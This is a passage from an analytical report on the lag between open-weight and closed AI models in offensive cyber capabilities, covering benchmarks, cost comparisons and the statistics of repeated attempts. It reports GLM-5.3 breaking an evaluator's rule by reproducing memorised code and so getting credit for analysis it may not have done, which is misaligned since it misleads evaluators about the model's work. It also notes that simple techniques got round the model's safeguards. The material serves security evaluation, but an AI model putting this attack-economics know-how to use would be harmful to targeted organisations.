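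The published figures of 4 and 7 months are separate results for GLM-5.2, not a margin of error around a single figure. The model lagged by four months on short tasks and by seven on a long one, a cyber range. AISI trusts the seven-month result less because it has far fewer cyber ranges than short tasks, although the other ranges gave broadly similar results.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro fits the published range of lags poorly. On The Last Ones it scored below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and behind the frontier in hacking even when it was released. A closed model had therefore reached DeepSeek's level by the time Sonnet 4.5 came out, so DeepSeek's lag on this network was at least seven months and may have been much longer. On long attacks alone, the lag of open-weight models in the spring of 2026 was hardly shorter than the 6 to 10 months of 2025. GLM-5.2 shortened it in June.

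The open models were also much cheaper to run:

| Comparison | Closed model | Open-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One run of 100 million tokens on a range | $85 (Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6) | $46 (GLM-5.2) |
| The same | $85 (Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6) | $1.19 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) |
| One short task that both models always solved | $15.17 (Opus 4.6) | $6.12 (GLM-5.2) |
| The same | $12.50 (Opus 4.5) | $0.28 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) |

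An attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs on the network for the price of one Opus run. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI rented the open models from other hosts, so other users could pay a different amount. The costs per short task cover only tasks that both models solved every time, so they leave out hard problems, where a cheap model may fail many times.

How long open developers would need to catch up with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 only began to emerge from measurements made in the autumn.

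### GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI published a lag estimate from its security index, the Cyber-ECI, on 16 October 2026, according to its *Open-weight models* page. Barry estimated that the score of GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the index, matched the closed frontier's score from 6 to 7 months earlier.

The estimated lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 can be counted from two dates. If it is counted from the model's announcement on 14 August, the closed frontier reached that level between mid-January and mid-February, around the time of Opus 4.6. A week after the result, however, Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, described it as a comparison between the best open-weight model at that time and the top closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). If the lag is counted from October, the closed frontier reached that level between mid-March and mid-April.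 GLM-5.3 would then have been only four to five months behind when Z.ai announced it, and the other two months would have passed since the announcement.

The first reading is more natural given Barry's wording, and it implies that GLM-5.3 had barely advanced beyond GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 had matched Opus 4.6 in June, and two months later GLM-5.3 would have matched a closed model of roughly the same age. Under the second reading, GLM-5.3 was well ahead of Opus 4.6 but still behind Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues' comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview fits the second reading better, though it is based on a shared ability rather than scores.

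On either reading, the hacking figure is no shorter than the lag for AI in general, which Epoch AI found averaged four months between January and May 2026. That doesn't establish that open-weight models lag more in hacking than in other areas, because the two figures come from different periods and the closed models' leap in hacking happened between them.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro on AISI's new ranges

By December AISI had built harder networks, and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well on them as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to vetted organisations in June, after the April jump. AISI published the result on 8 December in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), and *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the details of the runs.

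Both models ran in the same harness, with the standard hacking tools of Kali Linux and no internet connection. AISI tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards switched off. It tested Kimi as Moonshot offers it, and Kimi refused nothing, although AsiaOne reported that Moonshot had deliberately reduced the model's ability to attack.

A cyber range called Doing Life imitates a small company that has followed basic security guidance. Every machine runs real-time antivirus software and signs its network traffic, and weaker login methods are disabled. The model starts inside the network and has to complete 23 steps. Kimi completed all 23 in 3 of 10 attempts and reached step 20 on average. Mythos 5 completed them in 2 of 10 attempts and reached step 19 on average.

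In Doing Life Advanced, the model starts outside the network with no credentials, facing one deliberately vulnerable website. The machines behind it are patched, and the accounts have few privileges. Kimi completed all 23 steps in one of ten attempts. Mythos 5's best attempt ended at step 21, but the two models' averages were similar.

The hardest range, Zero Energy, has no planted route to the goal, and security reviewers knew of no way in. Neither model succeeded in any of its 12 attempts. OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The lag at this level began when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and has not yet ended.

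Faisal reports that a successful Kimi run cost about $42, with each attempt limited to 200 million tokens. An attacker also pays for failed runs. If those cost about the same, each success would cost about $140 on Doing Life and $420 on the advanced version, which is still trivial compared with a specialist's wages.

These results support "comparable" only loosely. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so either model could be considerably better than the other. Two models that both fail on Zero Energy could also be far apart in ability, so most of the evidence for the comparison comes from the two Doing Life ranges. AISI acknowledges that it cannot rule out modest differences. The networks had no defenders watching, no penalty for setting off alarms and no cloud services, and AISI did not test exploit development.

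Mythos 5 came out on 9 June. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro 137 days later, on 24 October Beijing time, which makes a lag of 4.5 months. According to Raschka, Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, which makes the lag 148 days, or 4.9 months. The longer lag is the relevant one for defenders because nobody could download the model until the weights were published. Both figures fall within the July range of 4 to 7 months, and AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held.

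The starting date is more doubtful than the end date. AISI treats Mythos 5 as the closed frontier of June, but a lag should start from the first closed model at that level. Epoch AI's *Compiling all the public evidence on Mythos Preview's cyber abilities* describes Mythos 5 as a modest improvement on its predecessor, Mythos Preview, in security benchmarks, and ten attempts per range are too few to detect a modest improvement. If Mythos Preview could have done about as well on these networks, the lag should be counted from 7 April, which makes it 6.6 months to the announcement or 6.9 months to the release of the weights.

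### Why Epoch AI and AISI differ

That alternative start date would make AISI's December result consistent with Epoch's six to seven months. Conversely, if Epoch had counted from October, GLM-5.3 would have been four to five months behind at its announcement, matching AISI's figure for Kimi. The choice of dates alone could therefore explain the whole disagreement. AISI's July range also already included a lag of just under seven months.

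There are probably real differences as well. Epoch built its index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which involve constructing exploits. AISI's ranges test whether a model can find a way through a network, where it can get far with stolen passwords and badly configured machines. Exploit construction seems to be a weak point of open-weight models. In an assessment published by NIST, CAISI's parent agency, Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, did not achieve the most serious kind of exploit on any of 41 ExploitBench tasks. An index made up largely of exploit construction will tend to show a longer lag than a test with none.

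Epoch and AISI also measured different models at different times. Closed frontier capability rose steeply between Opus 4.6 in February and Mythos Preview in April. An open-weight model whose capability falls between those two is matched to a date in February or March, and its lag looks long until a better open model appears. Once an open-weight model passes Mythos Preview's level, the lag drops quickly. GLM-5.3 may have been between the two in August, and Kimi K3.1 Pro may have passed Mythos Preview by November, at least at attacking networks. If so, both evaluators were right about the model they tested.

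Benchmark contamination cannot explain why Epoch's lag is longer than AISI's, because it would make Epoch's lag look shorter. Epoch's index draws on public evidence, and *How far behind are open models* compares 17 general benchmarks and suggests that public tests understate the gap by nearly half. If that also holds for security, the true lag on the skills Epoch measures is longer than 6 to 7 months, and the difference from AISI is wider.

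The table below gives the lag for each measurement. The minimum figures for 2025 and the two figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro follow from the models' scores and release dates.

| Published | Evaluator | Method | Open-weight model | Closed level it matched | Lag in months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2024 | University of Illinois | 15 disclosed flaws | All those tested | None; GPT-4 far ahead | Not measurable |
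| September 2025 | CAISI | CVE-Bench and Cybench | DeepSeek V3.1 | Below Opus 4 | At least 3 |
| Late 2025 | CAISI | CVE-Bench and Cybench | Kimi K2 Thinking | Below Opus 4 | At least 5.5 |
| July 2026, from tests in 2025 | AISI | Internal evaluations | Models of January to September 2025 | Not published | 6 to 10 |
| 2026 | Lyptus Research | Time horizons | GLM-5 | Frontier trend | 5.7 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Item response model, four benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4.3 |
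| July 2026 | AISI | 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4.3 |
| July 2026 | AISI | 70 short tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Opus 4.5, or slightly below | 5, possibly up to 8.5 |
| July 2026 | AISI | The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
| July 2026 | AISI | The Last Ones | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Below Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 |
| October 2026 | Barry for Epoch AI | Cyber-ECI | GLM-5.3 | Closed frontier of early 2026 | 6 to 7 (4 to 5 at announcement, if counted from October) |
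| December 2026 | AISI | Three new ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 | 4.5 to announcement, 4.9 to weights |

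## How the lag differs between finding, triaging and exploiting bugs and intruding on networks

Epoch AI and AISI got different lags partly because they tested different skills, and open-weight models are much closer to the frontier in some skills than in others. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it published scores on three security benchmarks. On CyberGym, where a model has to trigger known bugs, GLM-5.3 came first. On ExploitBench and ExploitGym, where a model has to turn bugs into working attacks, it was far behind the best closed models. These figures come from Z.ai's download page, *GLM-5.3*:

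| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CyberGym, % of tasks | 77.2 | 80.0 | 84.5 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench, % of flags | 24.4 | 32.2 | 54.4 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in 2 hours (of 869) | 29 | 36 | 105 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in 6 hours (of 869) | 39 | 70 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

Z.ai labels the Mythos 5 column "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)", but eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) attributes the scores to Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is the more likely source of such high exploit scores, because Fable 5 blocks security work that could be used in an attack.

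### Finding bugs

CyberGym, from the University of California, Berkeley, has 1,507 tasks based on real bugs in 188 open-source projects. OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service, found all of the bugs, which were disclosed between January 2017 and April 2025. The model has to produce an input that triggers a known bug in a C or C++ program, and a tool such as AddressSanitizer confirms the crash. In the PhotoBox example, the model would have to make the picture file with the overlong caption.

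This is only part of vulnerability discovery, because the model already knows that the program has a bug. The benchmark's four levels give the model different amounts of information. The IT company noze, in an article also called *GLM-5.3*, cites results for GPT-4.1, which solved 3.45% of tasks with the least information and 17.12% with the most. Z.ai's notes don't specify the level for its 84.5% score.

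GLM-5.3 leads Mythos 5 by 0.7 points, or about ten tasks, and Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 once on each task. A score near 84% on 1,507 tasks has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the two models are effectively tied. Z.ai's notes describe the setup for GLM-5.3, which had unlimited time, but not the setup behind the closed models' scores.

CyberGym may be too easy to separate the best models. GLM-5.3, Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek's August update, from four different developers, all score between 83.3% and 84.5%. Z.ai's gains have also shrunk as its scores have risen, from 43.2% for GLM-5 to 68.7% for GLM-5.1, 77.2% for GLM-5.2 and 84.5% for GLM-5.3. Kimi K3 scores 80.0%, close to Mythos 5, but Mythos 5 solved three to five times as many ExploitGym tasks as Kimi K3.

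It's also possible that open-weight models have caught up at triggering known bugs, but that this skill is a poor guide to the harder parts of discovery. A more demanding test, such as *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), would help settle this. It has 344 bug-hunting tasks in the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox and in the Linux kernel. The study's runs found three vulnerabilities and earned a $20,000 bounty from Google.

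The security firm Irregular's hardest test, FrontierCyber, consists of open-ended vulnerability research on real targets. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, reports that neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 solved anything on it. Both made progress, but neither demonstrated a security impact, which the test requires. Since a model can fail either by finding nothing or by failing to exploit what it finds, the result suggests a remaining gap in discovery but doesn't measure it.

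Discovery scores are also harder to interpret when a model remembers the code it is tested on. Irregular planted vulnerabilities in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. A model that remembers the original code can spot the change by comparing the two versions, without working out why the new code is unsafe. Recalled code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, Pogorelec reported. In some runs it gave the model an early clue, and in others it only confirmed what the model had already found.

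That broke no rules, but in a separate set of tests Irregular forbade GLM-5.3 to output code from memory. The model still repeatedly reproduced code word for word and used it to reach correct answers. An evaluator who checks only the answers would credit the model with analysis it may not have done. Cutting off internet access doesn't solve the problem, since the code is in the model's weights.

Irregular saw closed models use remembered code too, so this doesn't show that GLM-5.3's CyberGym score is more inflated than its rivals'. Every CyberGym bug was public by April 2025, and any model in the table could have learned from the fixes. The effect matters more for what the scores mean in practice, because a model looking for a new bug in a hospital's private software has no public original to compare the code with.

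Taken at face value, the CyberGym result implies a discovery lag of no more than 2.6 months, from Mythos 5's release on 9 June to the expected release of GLM-5.3's weights around 28 August. But if CyberGym scores don't separate strong models, Mythos Preview may have scored about as well in April, which would make the lag 4.7 months. The lag in triggering known bugs is therefore short, but probably longer than the table suggests.

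### Triaging reports

CyberGym also includes an experiment on finding new bugs, which shows how much work triage can involve. The experiment produced 759 inputs that crashed a program even after its developers had fixed the bug in question, so each input was triggering something else. Only 35 of them still crashed the latest version of the program, and manual review narrowed these to 9 distinct zero-days.

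Noze puts this at 84 raw crashes per confirmed zero-day and warns that a model that produces more candidates will mostly create more work for specialists. The ratio overstates the human work, because a computer can run 759 files against the latest version and discard those that no longer crash it. That left 35 cases for people to examine, or about four per zero-day.

AddressSanitizer can confirm that all 759 crashes were real, but it can't determine whether somebody has already reported a bug, whether two crashes have the same cause, or whether an attacker could do any harm with the bug. Some serious flaws don't cause a crash. For example, a hospital's website may be running normally when it shows one patient's records to another. Confirming that a report of such a flaw is real takes judgement, because someone has to understand what the program was supposed to do.

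CyberGym and ExploitBench cannot be used to measure the lag in triage because they score a model's successes and do not count its false alarms. In ExploitBench, a model can make repeated attempts within its limit and keeps credit for every success. Two models with equal scores could therefore leave their users with very different numbers of false alarms to check.

Irregular's testing suggests that open-weight models leave more of the triage to specialists. On FrontierCyber, Kimi K3 did relevant research on real software but didn't produce a validated result, so a specialist would still have had to establish whether each lead was a vulnerability. Irregular also found that Kimi K3 was more consistent than GLM-5.2 at interpreting the output of its tools correctly, which should help it discard bad leads. But both models are open-weight, so this comparison doesn't show how far either is behind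 closed models at triage.

### Developing exploits

ExploitBench, the benchmark built on 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, spreads its 16 flags over five tiers. They count down from 5 to 1, and a crash is only the second:

| Tier | What the model's code has to do | How the grader checks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | Run the part of V8 that the patch changed | Records which lines ran |
| 4 | Make the vulnerable version fail where the fixed version doesn't | Runs both versions and compares them |
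| 3 | Control memory inside V8's own sandbox | Sets random challenges that the code must answer |
| 2 | Read and write memory outside that sandbox | Sets random challenges there too |
| 1 | Redirect the program, then run code of the attacker's choice | Checks that the redirection or the code really worked |

The grader changes the memory layout between rounds, so an exploit that relies on a fixed address fails. The tiered grading helps measure a lag because it separates a model that can only crash a program from one that is a step short of taking it over. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) points out that many earlier benchmarks counted a crash as success.

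In the spring 2026 tests, the eight publicly available models reached the vulnerable code on nearly every bug and often caused crashes. Of these models, only GPT-5.5 ran arbitrary code, on one bug, and only when it used OpenAI's own command-line tool. Mythos Preview, a restricted model, did so on 18 of the 41 bugs. At that time, most of the gap in running arbitrary code was therefore between Mythos Preview and the other models, both open and closed.

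*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives Kimi K3, which came out in July, an ExploitBench score of 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. That difference is too large to be luck, because 41 failures in a row would be unlikely if Kimi K3 could succeed on more than about 7% of such tasks. Refusals don't explain it either, because Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from trying.

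A month later Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3, more than double GLM-5.2's score, but Z.ai gave the model three runs at each bug and counted every flag captured in any of them. CAISI's own assessment, published on 17 September, ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model in security. CAISI's ExploitBench result was about 9.8 flags out of 16, or 61%, also from three attempts, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report.

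That report mainly covers a test by Japan's AI Safety Institute, which almost reached the opposite conclusion. On 2 October the institute had said, based on GLM-5.2, that advanced exploit skills had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It then tested GLM-5.3, which averaged 0.61 flags out of 16, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2. According to the logs, GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing to the grader on 32 of the 41 tasks. After the institute changed three settings that control how the harness handles the model's reasoning and reran both models, GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34 flags and GLM-5.2 averaged 3.37, compared with 5.22 for Claude Opus 4.8.

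With one attempt per task, GLM-5.3 reached the top tier on 8 of the 41 flaws and executed arbitrary code on 7. Opus 4.8 reached the top tier once and GLM-5.2 never did. The institute estimated that GLM-5.3's whole run cost $679, which is about $97 per flaw on which it executed arbitrary code.

These figures put GLM-5.3 ahead of the closed models that the general public could use in the spring, but whether it matches Mythos Preview depends on the measure. On CyberGym, CAISI reported 61% for GLM-5.3, slightly above the 57.2% it had reported for Mythos Preview, although the two scores may not come from the same number of attempts. GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution on 7 flaws, far fewer than Mythos Preview's 18. From April to the expected release of GLM-5.3's weights is 4.7 months, so the lag was at most that long on CyberGym and at least that long in code execution. The difference between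 the stages is therefore less clear in months than in scores.

ExploitGym, which adds the Linux kernel and ordinary programs to V8, shows a wider gap. In six hours, GLM-5.3 solved 15% of the tasks, Mythos 5 28% and GPT-5.6 Sol 34%. GLM-5.3 solved 25 more tasks in six hours than in two, compared with 66 more for Mythos 5 and 77 more for GPT-5.6 Sol. The closed models' scores also rose by a larger proportion, so short tests will understate their lead. Z.ai adjusted the time limits for each open model's text generation speed, which favours fast models. It assumed 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3, which may be why Kimi K3 nearly doubled its score with the extra hours.

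In Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3, published on 29 September, Fasano and colleagues concluded that the model, like Mythos Preview, had strong abilities to build complete exploits without human help. They also found that simple techniques usually got around GLM-5.3's safeguards but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in making unrestricted models look dangerous, so its judgement about risk deserves some suspicion. The claim about exploits is easier to accept because CAISI and the Japanese institute, neither of which sells models, also found a large advance.

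None of these ExploitBench scores shows that a model can take over somebody's browser. The tests run V8 alone, while a real browser has further protection around it. The bugs are also public, so a model may have seen an analysis or an exploit during training. A model can also capture a flag without exploiting the intended bug. Noze reports that the share of captures that used the intended bug ranged from 36.4% to 83.1% across models.

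One possible reason for the larger gap in exploit development is a shortage of public exploits to train on. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each of the 41 flaws, and people don't usually give away exploits that valuable. Thousands of bug fixes, by contrast, are public. But developers of closed models face the same shortage, so it can explain the larger gap only if they have better private data or need less data.

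The shortage of published exploits seems to play a limited role at most. GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score after further training on the same base model, so Z.ai did not need to wait for more exploits to be published. Lee and Brumley found that the public models built useful steps towards an exploit for some bugs in WebAssembly, a code format for web pages, but none for bugs in V8's compiler, which require reasoning about several stages of optimisation at once. Mythos Preview succeeded with both kinds. The gap seems to reflect a threshold in reasoning ability more than a lack of examples.

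### Intruding on networks

In July, AISI and CAISI also ran Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, the simulated company network with a 32-step attack. It reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5 and GLM-5.2 reached 11. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had already done so, and the best two succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts. From Kimi K3's single success, AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack a small, weakly defended company by itself once it had a way in.

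Long attacks multiply small differences in reliability. Suppose that a model has a 95% chance of getting past each step, whatever happened earlier, and that one failure ends the attempt. Its chance of completing all 32 steps is:

0.95³² ≈ 0.19, or 19%

With a 90% chance at each step, the result is:

0.90³² ≈ 0.034, or 3.4%

A difference of five percentage points at each step makes the first model more than five times as likely to finish, though the difference would barely be noticeable on a single step.

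The July results provide a test of the same assumptions. If a model has a chance p of passing each step, it completes an average of p(1 − p³²)/(1 − p) steps. To average 11 steps, as GLM-5.2 did, p has to be about 0.92. Kimi K3's 17 steps require about 0.96, and the 28.5 steps of the best closed models require about 0.993. At these values, Kimi K3 should finish 25% of its attempts and the best closed models about 80%. They finished 10% and 60 to 70%. With ten attempts each, that's a reasonable fit, though a network with a few unusually hard steps would also fit. AISI had seen GLM-5.2 stall at step 11, which points to such steps.

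On these figures, Kimi K3 failed at about 4% of steps and the closed models at 0.7%, about a sixfold difference. A test of short tasks could easily miss this difference, but its effect compounded over the steps of the network intrusion.

But multiplying success rates across steps can't by itself make the lag longer in months. If open-weight models reached every level of reliability per step four months after closed ones, they would also complete the whole attack as often as closed ones had four months earlier. The lag can be longer on networks only if open-weight models are further behind in something that long attacks require and short tasks don't. GLM-5.2's July results are consistent with this, since it trailed by four months on AISI's short tasks and by nearly seven on the network.

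Kimi K3 did well on short tasks such as browser exploitation and forging certificates. Irregular thought the remaining gap had less to do with security knowledge than with staying coherent over a long operation and recovering from setbacks. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of multistage attacks, GLM-5.2 had often completed the reconnaissance or an early break-in but never a whole scenario. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve one.

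Closed models started solving CyScenarioBench scenarios only in early 2026. Kimi K3's weights came out on 27 July, so the lag to a first success was roughly four to seven months. Pogorelec traces closed models' progress on the benchmark back to GPT-5.2, from mid-December, which suggests the lag was closer to seven months. However, a first success is a weak basis for comparison because a single lucky run can produce it.

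GLM-5.3 completed 3 of the 13 scenarios at least once each and refused none. It moved through several machines and repaired its own tools when they failed, showing persistence that GLM-5.2 had lacked. Irregular called this its strongest result for an open-weight model, but AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. The rule violations described earlier came from the source code tests, so they cast more doubt on GLM-5.3's ability to find bugs than on these three attacks, which required reaching a target inside a network.

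Open-weight models soon closed much of the gap in network intrusion. By early November, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did about as well as Mythos 5 on two of AISI's newer and better-defended ranges. Moonshot reached that level a little over three months after releasing Kimi K3's weights.

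## Repeated attempts and automatic crash checks as a substitute for a stronger model

A model that succeeds only once in a hundred attempts can still be useful to an attacker who can make a hundred attempts and recognise the one that worked. Attackers looking for bugs can often do both. They download a copy of the program, run a cheap open-weight model on it repeatedly, and lose only computing time when it fails. Failure is riskier on a live network, where it can set off an alarm, so repetition is more useful for finding bugs and developing exploits than for intrusion.

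### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model has a chance p of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success, known as pass@k, is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, an attacker who stops at the first success will, on average, make 1/p attempts and spend c/p dollars.

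The example below uses invented success rates and two prices from AISI's July 2026 study: $0.28 per task for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5.

| | Cheap model | Strong model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of success per attempt (invented) | 2% | 50% |
| Cost per attempt | $0.28 | $12.50 |
| Number of attempts | 100 | 3 |
| Chance of at least one success | 87% | 87.5% |
| Cost of all the attempts | $28 | $37.50 |
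| Average cost per success, stopping at the first | $14 | $25 |

The cheap model costs about 45 times less per attempt, so it costs less per success whenever its success rate is more than one forty-fifth of the strong model's, which here means above 1.1%. These prices exclude hard tasks, which would probably cost more per attempt.

An evaluator doesn't know p and has to estimate pass@k from a limited number of runs. If s of n runs succeeded, the standard estimator is:

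pass@k ≈ 1 − (n − s choose k) / (n choose k)

This estimator gives the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain at least one success. With 2 successes in 10 runs, there are 120 possible groups of three, and 56 of them contain no success, so the estimate for three attempts is 53%. Putting the observed rate of 20% into the first formula gives 49%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) recommends the estimator because using the observed rate in the first formula gives results too low on average.

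If every run failed, the estimated chance of at least one success in k attempts is zero for any k, but as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out, the true chance may still be above zero. Kimi K3.1 Pro failed all 12 of its attempts at AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy. A model with a 22% chance of success on each attempt would fail all 12 about one time in twenty.

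Two years before these measurements, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tried the method on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real programming problems with automatic tests. The open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% of the problems in one attempt and 56% in 250 attempts, while the best system of the time solved 43% in one attempt. With five attempts, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 29.6% for $10.80 in total. Two stronger models solved fewer in one attempt and cost more, with GPT-4o solving 24% for $39 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 26.7% for $51.

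*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) found a similar but weaker effect in hacking. The study ran models on Cybench's capture-the-flag challenges with a spending limit for each challenge. A higher limit allowed longer attempts rather than more of them, but it still used money to make up for ability. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a smaller sibling of V4-Pro, solved 76.1% of challenges with a limit of $0.80 and 86.4% with a limit of $2.10. At the higher limit it beat Claude Opus 4.8, which solved 76.2% at more than twice the cost per solved challenge, but not GPT-5.5, which solved 94.1% at $1.16 each. Raising DeepSeek's limit brought diminishing returns, since each additional challenge it solved cost about $4.60.

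Some of the closed models in that comparison would be of little or no use to an attacker. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106, while DeepSeek V4 Flash refused none.

### Crashes as an automatic check

Repeated attempts help little if you can't tell which one succeeded. Brown and colleagues showed this with mathematics problems that had no automatic check. Increasing the number of answers per problem from 100 to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. But the methods they used to pick one answer, such as taking the most common one, improved at most from 40.5% to 41.4%.

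AddressSanitizer is a very good automatic check for memory-safety bugs. When the program is built, it adds instructions that record which memory is in use, leave forbidden zones around each block, and check every read and write against that record. In the PhotoBox example, the caption's 201st byte would land in a forbidden zone, and the tool would stop the program and report the place in the code. The check requires no judgement and uses very little computing power, so an attacker can leave a hundred attempts running overnight and look only at those that ended in a crash.

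Most of the effort in finding a bug goes into producing an input that reaches it. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 300 runs in which the model Qwen3.8-Flash searched open-source projects for bugs. Checking a suspicion cost 11.1 times as much as forming one, and checks took up 73.8% of the running time. An average run produced 32 suspicions. The model began checking 24 of them but abandoned 63% of those checks, so it completed about nine.

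Zhang and colleagues turned this cost into a defence. They added harmless decoys to the source code that look like real vulnerabilities, but whose dangerous line runs only under a condition no input can meet. In one version, the input must be a number whose square leaves a particular remainder when divided by N, the product of two large secret primes. The defender, who knows the primes, can prove that no such number exists, but determining this without them is a hard mathematical problem. On the same budget, five models found between 38.7% and 60.4% fewer real bugs in code with decoys than in code without them. Warning the model about decoys helped only a little, as it still found 37.2% fewer real bugs than a model given the same warning and code without decoys.

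Logic flaws, such as one that lets a hospital website show one patient's records to another, have no equivalent of AddressSanitizer. *ABSENTIA* (2026), a tool that looks for missing permission checks in web applications, uses a language model to judge its findings. A security reviewer who hadn't seen the model's verdicts agreed with 82% of them in one set of findings and 89% in another. But the two sets differed in accuracy by seven percentage points according to the model's verdicts and by only one point according to the reviewer's. An automatic judge with errors of that size can't reliably detect small improvements.

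Exploits are easier to check than logic flaws if there is a suitable test. ExploitBench's random challenges, for example, make it hard for a model to fake control of memory. Without such a test, a model judges its own work poorly. *Ulysses* (2026), a system for building web exploits, checks success separately because the agent that writes an exploit can't reliably tell whether it worked. Severity is even harder to check. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) notes that a working exploit proves that an attacker can reach the flaw but doesn't show how much damage the attack could do.

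An unreliable check limits what repetition can achieve, whatever the budget. Suppose each attempt has a chance p of producing a real solution and a chance f of producing a wrong one that passes the check. The first result to pass is then real with probability:

p / (p + f)

This formula does not include the number of attempts. If f is 1%, 98% of accepted results are correct for a model with a 50% success rate, but only 67% are correct for a model with a 2% success rate. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found that the gap is wider in practice, because weaker models also produced more wrong programs that passed the tests. When they counted a wrong answer as a loss, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

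### Where repetition stops helping

Repeated attempts can substitute for a stronger model only if the cheap model can occasionally solve the task. When p is zero, the formula c/p has no finite value. Brown and colleagues gave Pythia, a family of small models, 10,000 attempts at each of a set of competitive programming problems, and the models solved none. A buyer who has only seen a model fail can't tell whether another thousand attempts would help.

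Average success rates can hide this problem. Suppose a model succeeds on 2% of its attempts across 100 tasks. If it has a 2% chance on every task, 100 attempts at each will solve about 87 tasks. But if it has a 50% chance on four tasks and no chance on the other 96, the average is still 2%, and 100 attempts at each will solve only those four. Real benchmarks fall somewhere in between. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that the chance of failing a single task falls exponentially with more attempts, while the average over many tasks can improve much more slowly because the tasks still unsolved are mostly the hardest ones.

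Security tests show the same pattern. *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can find vulnerabilities in mobile apps, ran each of 250 configurations twice. The agent succeeded both times in 47 of them, once in 30 and never in 173, a success rate of 24.8% per attempt. It therefore solved 77 configurations at least once, compared with the roughly 109 expected if all had been equally hard.

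Weak models gained even less from a second attempt in *Cyber-Zero* (2025). On a set of capture-the-flag challenges, the open-weight Qwen3-14B solved 2.0% with one attempt and 3.0% with two, a gain about half as large as the formula predicts for equally hard tasks. A version with further security training went from 7.7% to 9.6%, about a quarter of the predicted gain.

Attempts can also fail together because the model makes the same mistake each time. *UpSkill* (2026) gives a rough correction, in which ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two attempts:

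effective number of attempts ≈ k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If the attempts have a correlation of only 0.1, 100 of them are equivalent to about nine independent ones. The cheap model in the earlier example would then succeed 17% of the time for its $28, instead of 87%.

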